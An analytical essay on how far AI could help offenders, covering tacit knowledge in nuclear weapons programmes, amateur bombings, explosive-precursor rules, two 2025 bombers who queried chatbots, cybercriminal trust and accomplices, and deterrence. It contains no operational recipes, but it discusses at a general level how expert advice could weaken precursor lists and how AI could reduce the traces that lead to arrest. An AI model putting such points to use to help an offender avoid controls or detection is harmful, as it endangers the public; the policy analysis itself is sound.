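In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which would be lost when the designers died if they had stopped work and trained no successors. A later government would then have to go through something like the original invention again. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) builds on this idea and treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament permanent.

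The main evidence is how long it took to copy the first bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper version of the argument, points out that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

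These delays don't show the effect of know-how alone, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the material. Livermore's early history is better evidence. When the United States founded the laboratory in 1952, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory, had written down, and they had enough material. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis adds that the team had chosen unfamiliar designs, so inexperience was only part of the problem.

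Experienced designers are also rare. According to Dennis, American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and they had only about 50 good designers at the height of the Cold War. Designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that even a million lines of simulation code did not replace human judgement.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, and that South Africa to some extent did so. Their argument is therefore stronger for a modern arsenal than for a single crude bomb. A terrorist might settle for one crude bomb, but most governments want reliable weapons.

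### Money without a bomb

Libya tried to make up for its lack of expertise by buying from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a smuggling network and apparently promised it a complete system for making nuclear weapons. Dennis could not identify anyone in Libya able to use such a system, and notes that its ruler, Muammar Qadhafi, had also bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in the armed forces could operate. A buyer with so little expertise is easy to cheat, and Dennis suggests that foreign agencies could have ended the programme by sabotaging the goods. Libya gave up the programme in 2003, after 33 years. It never received a complete working system, so we can reasonably infer, but not demonstrate, that it could not have used one.

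Hymans looked for a pattern across all 17 projects.

| | Launched before 1970 | Launched since 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 10 |
| Succeeded by 2012 | 7 | 3, with Iran undecided |
| Average time to succeed | About 7 years | About 17 years |

The trend is surprising, since the science became more widely known over the same period and most of the later countries had already run a research reactor. Hymans blames management. Nuclear projects need many scientists and technicians to do careful work for years, and rulers with weak institutions tend to bully them or interfere with their work.

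*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of the book, summarises the Iraqi example. The programme was making slow progress until 1987, when Saddam Hussein's relative Hussein Kamel took it over, abruptly changed its method of enrichment and threatened scientists with impossible deadlines. Kamel also bought equipment on the black market, which made the programme more visible abroad. After ten years and a billion dollars, the new method had produced no enriched uranium. China was much poorer than oil-rich Iraq, but its programme succeeded under a gifted organiser, Nie Rongzhen, whom Mao Zedong mostly left alone.

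The figures could also have other explanations. By 1970, most countries with strong industries had built the bomb or decided against it, so countries with weaker industries made the later attempts, and they faced the treaty and tighter export controls. Hymans considers the treaty and economic resources among other factors and finds them helpful but insufficient. The average of 17 years also means little because it covers only three later successes, ranging from five years in South Africa to 29 in North Korea.

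Iraq had no fissile material because its people could not make its enrichment machines work, so it is misleading to treat material and skill as separate limits on a state. Given enough time and money, a state with skilled people can make the material, but a terrorist group almost certainly can't.

### Which of these gaps could AI fill?

AI would have helped the unsuccessful programmes to very different degrees.

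| Who | What was missing | What AI advice could add |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | People able to run purchased equipment | Explanations and help with faults, but no trained operators |
| Iraq | Competent management | Engineering advice, if anyone dared to act on it |
| Yugoslavia | Good organisation, and scientists who stayed in the country | Some of the desk work of those who left |
| Argentina | Honest expert advice | A second opinion |
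| A terrorist group | Fissile material | Nothing |

The Argentine row refers to Juan Perón, who ruled after the Second World War and believed Ronald Richter, an Austrian fraudster who claimed to possess nuclear secrets. A chatbot could have explained what was wrong with Richter's claims, but so could Argentina's own physicists, whom Perón had alienated.

AI would most plausibly shorten the path for a state that already has money, patience and some industry. It can do calculations, search the technical literature and suggest why a machine keeps failing, and its work is not lost to emigration or to low morale under bad managers. Tacit knowledge can also become obsolete. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands" and now runs on a machine that any laboratory can buy. However, export controls restrict the equivalent machines for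 fissile material, and people still have to build and maintain them.

Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay gives other governments time to notice a programme and respond with diplomacy or sanctions. If AI cut a 17-year project to ten years, material would still be what governments need to control, but they would have seven fewer years to do it.

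### Written instructions and practice

Unlike the materials for nuclear weapons, the ingredients of ordinary explosives have everyday uses, and instructions have circulated in print and online for decades. If a lack of written knowledge were the main obstacle, bombings by amateurs should be common and usually successful.

In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) distinguishes technical knowledge from practical skill, much as others distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Kenney argues that the internet spreads technical knowledge well but is a poor source of practical skill, which also varies from place to place.

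The argument draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, which Kenney describes in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). The plotters whose car bombs failed in London and Glasgow in 2007 included medical doctors, whose education evidently did not make up for a lack of practical skill. Two years earlier, petty criminals had bombed London's transport system, killing 56 people, including themselves. Two of them had trained in Pakistan, and all of them knew Britain well. The group that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 included experienced drug traffickers, whose contacts led them to a former miner with access to explosives.

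Plotters must practise to become competent, but each time they do, neighbours or the police may notice. Some training camps let students fire weapons or set off bombs only on the last day, which helps the camp avoid detection but leaves the students with little experience.

Kenney's evidence predates both good instructional video and chatbots, and it covers only Islamist militants. There are also counter-examples, such as Anders Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist with no military training who worked alone for months and in 2011 set off a car bomb in Oslo that killed eight people. A patient person can therefore sometimes overcome the obstacle.

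AI fits neither of Kenney's categories neatly. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can try to answer questions about a failed attempt. Its advice could reduce the number of rehearsals a plotter needs, and so the risk of discovery. If each rehearsal has a 10 per cent chance of alerting the police, the chance of discovery is 57 per cent with eight rehearsals and 34 per cent with four. AI can also supply some local knowledge. Two of the men al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the September 2001 attacks were veteran fighters who struggled to learn English or rent a flat in California, and a chatbot could help with both tasks.

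### Rules on explosive precursors

Precursors are the ordinary products from which people make home-made explosives. An EU regulation adopted in 2019 bars the public from buying or possessing the most dangerous ones above set concentrations, although member states may license some purchases. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and businesses must report significant thefts and losses. Britain has a similar licensing system. The United States had no comparable national limit on retail sales in 2025.

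These rules make materials somewhat scarcer, but their larger effect is probably on detection. Farms and factories still need the products, so a determined buyer may still get them, but each purchase gives a shopkeeper a chance to call the police. The rules rely on lists, so expert advice about substitutes, from a person or AI, could weaken them. The duty to report odd behaviour is harder to get round. Few studies have measured how many attacks such rules prevent, partly because an abandoned plot leaves little evidence.

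### Two attackers who used chatbots

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger shot himself just before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped plan Tesla cybertruck attack, police say* reports minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The local sheriff, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, knew of no earlier US case in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device".

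There is little sign that ChatGPT helped Livelsberger much. He was a special forces soldier who had served twice in Afghanistan, according to Fortune (2025), so he started with far more skill than a novice. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT had given him only information already available on the internet, along with warnings. A later Fortune article (2025) noted that the public knew some of his questions but not the answers. Without the answers, nobody outside the investigation can judge how much more ChatGPT gave him than a web search would have.

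On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus died bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The clinic was closed, but the explosion injured four people, Audacy reports. Prosecutors said Bartkus had asked an AI chat application about explosives in January, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). This looks more like a case of uplift, since the public account includes no mention of professional training.

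But Bartkus had other help. The Department of Justice accused Daniel Park, from Washington state, of shipping him large amounts of precursors, but Park died in custody in June 2025 before any court tested the charge. Park came to stay with Bartkus three days after the chatbot conversation, and relatives later told investigators that the two men had been "running experiments" in the garage. OPB reports that the family had not raised any concerns with officials. Bartkus had materials, a partner and a place to practise as well as a chatbot, and the public evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

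## Accomplices, motive and the risk of arrest

Guy Bartkus allegedly got his chemicals from a partner, who also stayed with him. Partners are useful in most serious crimes, but any of them can cheat, demand a share or go to the police. An offender also has to want to do the harm and usually has to expect to get away with it. These constraints can prevent a crime even when skill and materials are plentiful.

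### How criminals come to trust strangers

Cybercriminals have built an industry with specialists, suppliers and firms. We might expect them to work alone or in very small groups, because a criminal who is cheated by another can't sue, and online may not even know whom to threaten. Lusthaus tries to explain how they built it in *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025). The study draws on seven years of fieldwork in 20 countries, including interviews with almost 250 people, mostly police and security professionals but also 20 former cybercriminals.

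Lusthaus attributes trust between criminals to reputation and enforcement. Two people who expect to keep trading have a reason to be honest with each other, but this only helps people who already know each other. Around 2000, online forums extended this incentive to thousands of strangers. Unlike the chat rooms criminals had used before, forums kept old posts, so buyers could check the history of a seller's nickname, and a seller who cheated could lose the reputation built under it. Administrators could also ban cheats, settle disputes and provide escrow.

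Maintaining this order takes money and time. Escrow providers usually charge 3 to 5 per cent. Elite forums often require two members to vouch for each newcomer, and may punish those members if the newcomer cheats. Cheating is still common. One former cybercriminal told Lusthaus, "you're in the business of stealing money, you're going to get ripped off".

Lusthaus and a colleague were able to classify 160 disputes in the archive of Darkode, a closed forum that police shut down in 2015. The most common complaint, in 22 per cent of them, was that a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. The median loss was $300. Administrators banned the accused in 12.5 per cent of disputes and ordered compensation in 9.4 per cent, while most of the others had no clear outcome. These figures show that vetting did not remove the risk of being cheated, but without a count of successful deals they can't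 show how often members cheated.

Cybercriminals cooperated less when the police made strangers riskier to trust, which is better evidence that trust limits cybercrime. In the mid-2000s an undercover FBI agent, Keith Mularski, became an administrator of DarkMarket, then perhaps the leading English-language forum. Arrests followed, and many experienced criminals retreated to small private groups. Others work with people they know in person, which brings back the threat of violence. Cooperation had grown when forums made strangers easier to trust, but online commerce was also growing quickly after 2000, so the forums can't account for all of the earlier expansion.

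### Replacing an accomplice with AI

Suppose each of a gang's ten members has a 5 per cent chance per year of informing on the others or accidentally leading the police to them. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one member exposes the gang in a given year is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If AI lets three people do the same work, the chance falls to 14 per cent, and they split the proceeds three ways instead of ten.

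The AI can help the gang even if it is no better than the people it replaces and those people are easy to find. Criminal job adverts suggest that gangs able to hire programmers can do so cheaply, but the wage doesn't include the risk that a new programmer will inform on the gang. An offender who is too afraid of informers to hire anyone could gain a great deal from an AI system that is only as good as an ordinary employee.

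AI reduces a gang's risk of exposure less if the accomplices most likely to expose it are the ones AI can't replace. People who handle money leave traces in banks and may know little about the gang they are protecting. Suppose seven members do screen work and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the gang, while three handle money and each has a 12 per cent chance. Replacing all seven screen workers with AI reduces the gang's overall risk only from 41 to 32 per cent.

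Some crimes also need a particular kind of accomplice. According to Coveware, the Medusa ransomware gang, which usually attacks whatever it can get into, tried to bribe an insider for access to a company far larger than its normal victims. AI could have written the offer, but the gang would still have needed an employee willing to accept it.

### Are more offenders working alone?

If AI is replacing accomplices, more offenders should be working alone. Extortionists with no known gang, or "lone wolves", were the largest category in Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, at 17 per cent. Their share was 10 per cent two years earlier, according to *Ever More Toxic Ransomware Brands Breed Lone Wolf Operators*, a report reposted by the blogger Dissent (2024).

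This is weak evidence for an effect of AI. Coveware's percentages imply only about a hundred cases in the 2026 quarter, so a rise of this size could be due to chance. The share had already surged by 2024 for other reasons. According to Coveware's summaries from the time, the large gangs Alphv and LockBit had collapsed, some ransomware developers had cheated their partners, and attackers were trying to hide their identities. The label "lone wolf" also only means that the attacker doesn't use a gang's name, so a lone wolf may still have helpers.

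Large gangs still carry out many attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that five groups claimed more than 40 per cent of the attacks that GuidePoint recorded in the second quarter of 2026. The insurer Cowbell found that seven groups were behind more than two thirds of the cases in which it could identify the attacker, according to Claims Journal (2026). Both counts probably miss many lone operators, who may have no website for naming victims and are harder to identify. GuidePoint also counted a record number of named groups, as we would expect if starting one had become easier.

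Hughes and colleagues extended their forum study to mid-2026 with a briefer analysis, and still found little sign of the "crime-gang-in-a-box" that would let one person do a whole gang's work. AI coding became common on the forums from January 2026, but it mostly helped people who were already skilled. Discussions of agents were largely about dull administration and running fake accounts. The study ends before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC reported from September. It is plausible that AI will replace accomplices, but there is little direct evidence that it has done so.

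### Engineers among violent extremists

Motive limits the worst crimes more than it limits theft, because many people want money and very few want to kill strangers. In Becker's model, skilled people also have better lawful wages to lose. Someone with ten years of training in virology usually has a career, colleagues and a reputation to lose as well. People who want to commit mass murder are unlikely to have that training already, and would have to keep the same aim for years to get it.

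Skill and motive may be related, however. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 178 who had entered higher education and whose subject was known, 78 (44 per cent) had chosen engineering. Engineers made up 18 per cent of male students in the countries with enrolment data, so the odds of being an engineer were about three and a half times as high among the militants. Among extremists in Western countries, 13 of the 22 whose subject was known were engineers.

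Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that violent groups recruited engineers for their technical skills, and trust seemed to matter more in choosing recruits. A few specialists usually made the bombs, while many engineers in Hamas were managers. Groups with mostly poorly educated members, such as the IRA and the Tamil Tigers, do not seem to have been less destructive than others. This suggests that engineering skill was not what limited bombings and shootings, though the same may not be true of weapons that require much rarer expertise.

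Gambetta and Hertog instead blame both temperament and disappointed ambition. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 per cent of engineers were both religious and conservative, the highest share in any field, compared with 11 per cent of social scientists. In much of the Middle East, engineers were an admired elite whose job prospects worsened from the 1970s. Saudi Arabia, where engineers could still find good jobs, was the exception. Only two of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject was known were engineers, compared with about nine expected at the main sample's rate.

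The Saudi comparison supports the idea that good careers keep skilled people out of violence, but it involves only 20 people from a country that differs from its neighbours in many other ways. Poor job prospects also can't explain why engineers were so common among Western extremists, so Gambetta and Hertog add temperament as a second explanation. Their evidence for this comes mostly from American academics, who may not resemble engineers in Cairo or Gaza. The evidence that engineers were over-represented is much stronger than the evidence for either explanation. Even so, only a tiny share of engineers became violent militants.

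### How many people have both skill and motive?

A simple calculation helps to show how much AI could change this. The expected number of people with both the skill and the motive for some terrible act is

B = N × s × m × k

where N is the population, s the share with the skill and m the share with the motive. The last term, k, is how much more common the motive is among skilled people than in the population as a whole. If skill and motive are independent, k is 1.

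In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, one in 10,000 has the skill and one in a million has the motive, so there are 10,000 skilled people and 100 motivated ones. If skill and motive are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.01, so there is about a 1 per cent chance that the country contains even one. If AI makes the skill available to one adult in 100, the expected number rises to one. If AI makes it available to everybody, all 100 motivated people have it.

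| How common the motive is among skilled people | Expected number with both | Number if everybody has the skill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the average | 0.001 | 100 | 100,000-fold |
| Average (independence) | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000-fold |
| Nine times the average | 0.09 | 100 | About 1,100-fold |

The last row is based roughly on Gambetta and Hertog's figures, in which engineers' share of the main sample was about nine times their share of working men in the same countries, excluding Singapore. The correlation between skill and motive greatly affects the starting risk but makes no difference once everybody has the skill. AI therefore increases risk by the largest proportion where good careers or professional habits had made skilled people less likely to have a motive.

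These increases are upper limits on what skill alone could do. The 100 people would still need materials, patience and luck, and most would probably never try. But more people might also become motivated if an attack seemed more achievable. Righetti's estimates assumed that AI could double the share of capable people who try.

The calculation also assumes that everyone acts alone. A group can combine one member's motive with another's skill, as Aum Shinrikyo tried to do. But most plotters would have to approach an expert and reveal what they wanted, and the expert could call the police. Expertise from an AI system would let them avoid that conversation.

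### Could layoffs create more criminals?

AI could also give people a motive for crime by eliminating lawful jobs. Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility that laid-off programmers will turn to crime, and suggest that this may be the most important way AI affects cybercrime.

Lusthaus provides some historical support for this. Russia, Ukraine and several of their neighbours kept strong technical education after communism, but their technology industries offered too few good jobs. Some talented programmers joined criminal start-ups, and a former Ukrainian police officer told Lusthaus that many cybercriminals there had dreamed of opening a lawful business. Weak policing and corruption probably contributed too, so high unemployment among programmers elsewhere might not have the same effect.

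In 2026, forum users complained that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. Many finished a project with AI but could not make money from it, and some supplemented their income from fraud with low-paid manual work. If AI lowers what lawful companies have to pay programmers, it also lowers what gangs have to pay them, so a laid-off developer may find that crime pays badly too. The argument that layoffs push people into crime is therefore stronger for those who can organise a business or deceive victims than for those who can only write code.

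Unemployment is much more likely to lead people to theft than to mass murder. Gambetta and Hertog link disappointed careers to political violence, but only when combined with a suitable temperament, an ideology and harsh repression. Governments can also try to keep young hackers out of crime. Britain's Cyber Choices and the Dutch Hack_Right programme steer them towards lawful work, although Lusthaus says such schemes need more evaluation. Steering them towards such work will be harder if there are fewer junior jobs.

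### Certainty and severity of punishment

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on both deterrents in Becker's model in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the punishment. Making long prison sentences longer does little to deter people. This may be because someone who doesn't expect to be caught pays little attention to the sentence, and a tenth year in prison is too distant to affect a decision made today.

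Most of this research concerns ordinary crime within one country. Cybercriminals often work from countries where prosecution or extradition is unlikely, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes, so longer sentences in the victim's country can have little effect on them. Western police have increasingly responded by disrupting the criminals' technology, for example by seizing servers.

### What takedowns achieve

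*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, measured the effect of police action on "booters", cheap services that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. But in December 2018 the FBI combined arrests with the seizure of many booters at once. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks, and the market saw lasting changes. The wider action worked better, but booter customers, who pay only a few tens of dollars a month, are probably easier to discourage than a ransomware gang.

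Google similarly concludes that takedowns can have important temporary effects on cybercrime in general, but that other groups quickly replace those the police disrupt. After the action against LockBit in February 2024, the share of Coveware's clients who paid a ransom rose from 28 per cent in the first quarter to 36 per cent in the second. Some less prominent gangs took record sums. Payments might have been even higher without the takedown.

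The damage to trust may matter more than the lost servers. Lusthaus recommends that police target the institutions that let criminals cooperate on a large scale, such as forums and escrow, but says this approach needs more testing. AI could make it less effective, because a fraudster who uses an AI agent instead of hiring a programmer isn't affected by distrust among programmers. Police could still make it harder for the fraudster to trust a money launderer.

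### Does AI make arrest more or less likely?

AI reduces some of the traces that lead to an arrest. An offender who uses it may need fewer partners, which leaves fewer people who might inform, and can disguise a writing style or native language that would otherwise help investigators. However, AI-assisted attacks are often conspicuous, and an operator who relies on an agent may not notice its mistakes. Even so, detecting an attack is easier than arresting the attacker. A bank may see thousands of failed logins without knowing who is responsible, or may learn that the person lives in a country that will not extradite them.

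Using a commercial AI model adds to an offender's risk of arrest, because the company can watch for misuse and keep records that the police may later obtain. Hughes and colleagues note that forum users worry about this. Anthropic detected the espionage group of 2025 through the group's use of Anthropic's product. An offender who runs an open model on a private computer avoids this risk, and such models have improved a great deal. Investigators can use AI too, for example to search seized messages in several languages, but they still need enough officers to make the arrests.

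AI could lower the chance of arrest by overwhelming the police, even if it made no attack harder to trace. If the police can solve 1,000 cases a year and attacks increase from 20,000 to 100,000 a year, the share they solve falls from 5 to 1 per cent. On Nagin's evidence, longer sentences would not make up for the lower chance of arrest.

An offender who makes more attacks, though, can face a higher overall risk of arrest even if each attack is less risky. Someone who makes 50 attacks a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to arrest, has about a 5 per cent chance of being caught that year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 500 and lowers the risk of each to 0.02 per cent, the yearly chance rises to about 10 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger in practice.

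The threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, as Livelsberger and Bartkus both did. The police have to learn of the plan beforehand to stop such a person, and they may do so through a worried friend, a supplier or a failed rehearsal. A chatbot removes some of the reasons to involve other people. The company that runs it may see the questions before an attack, but in both men's cases the conversations became public only after the explosion.
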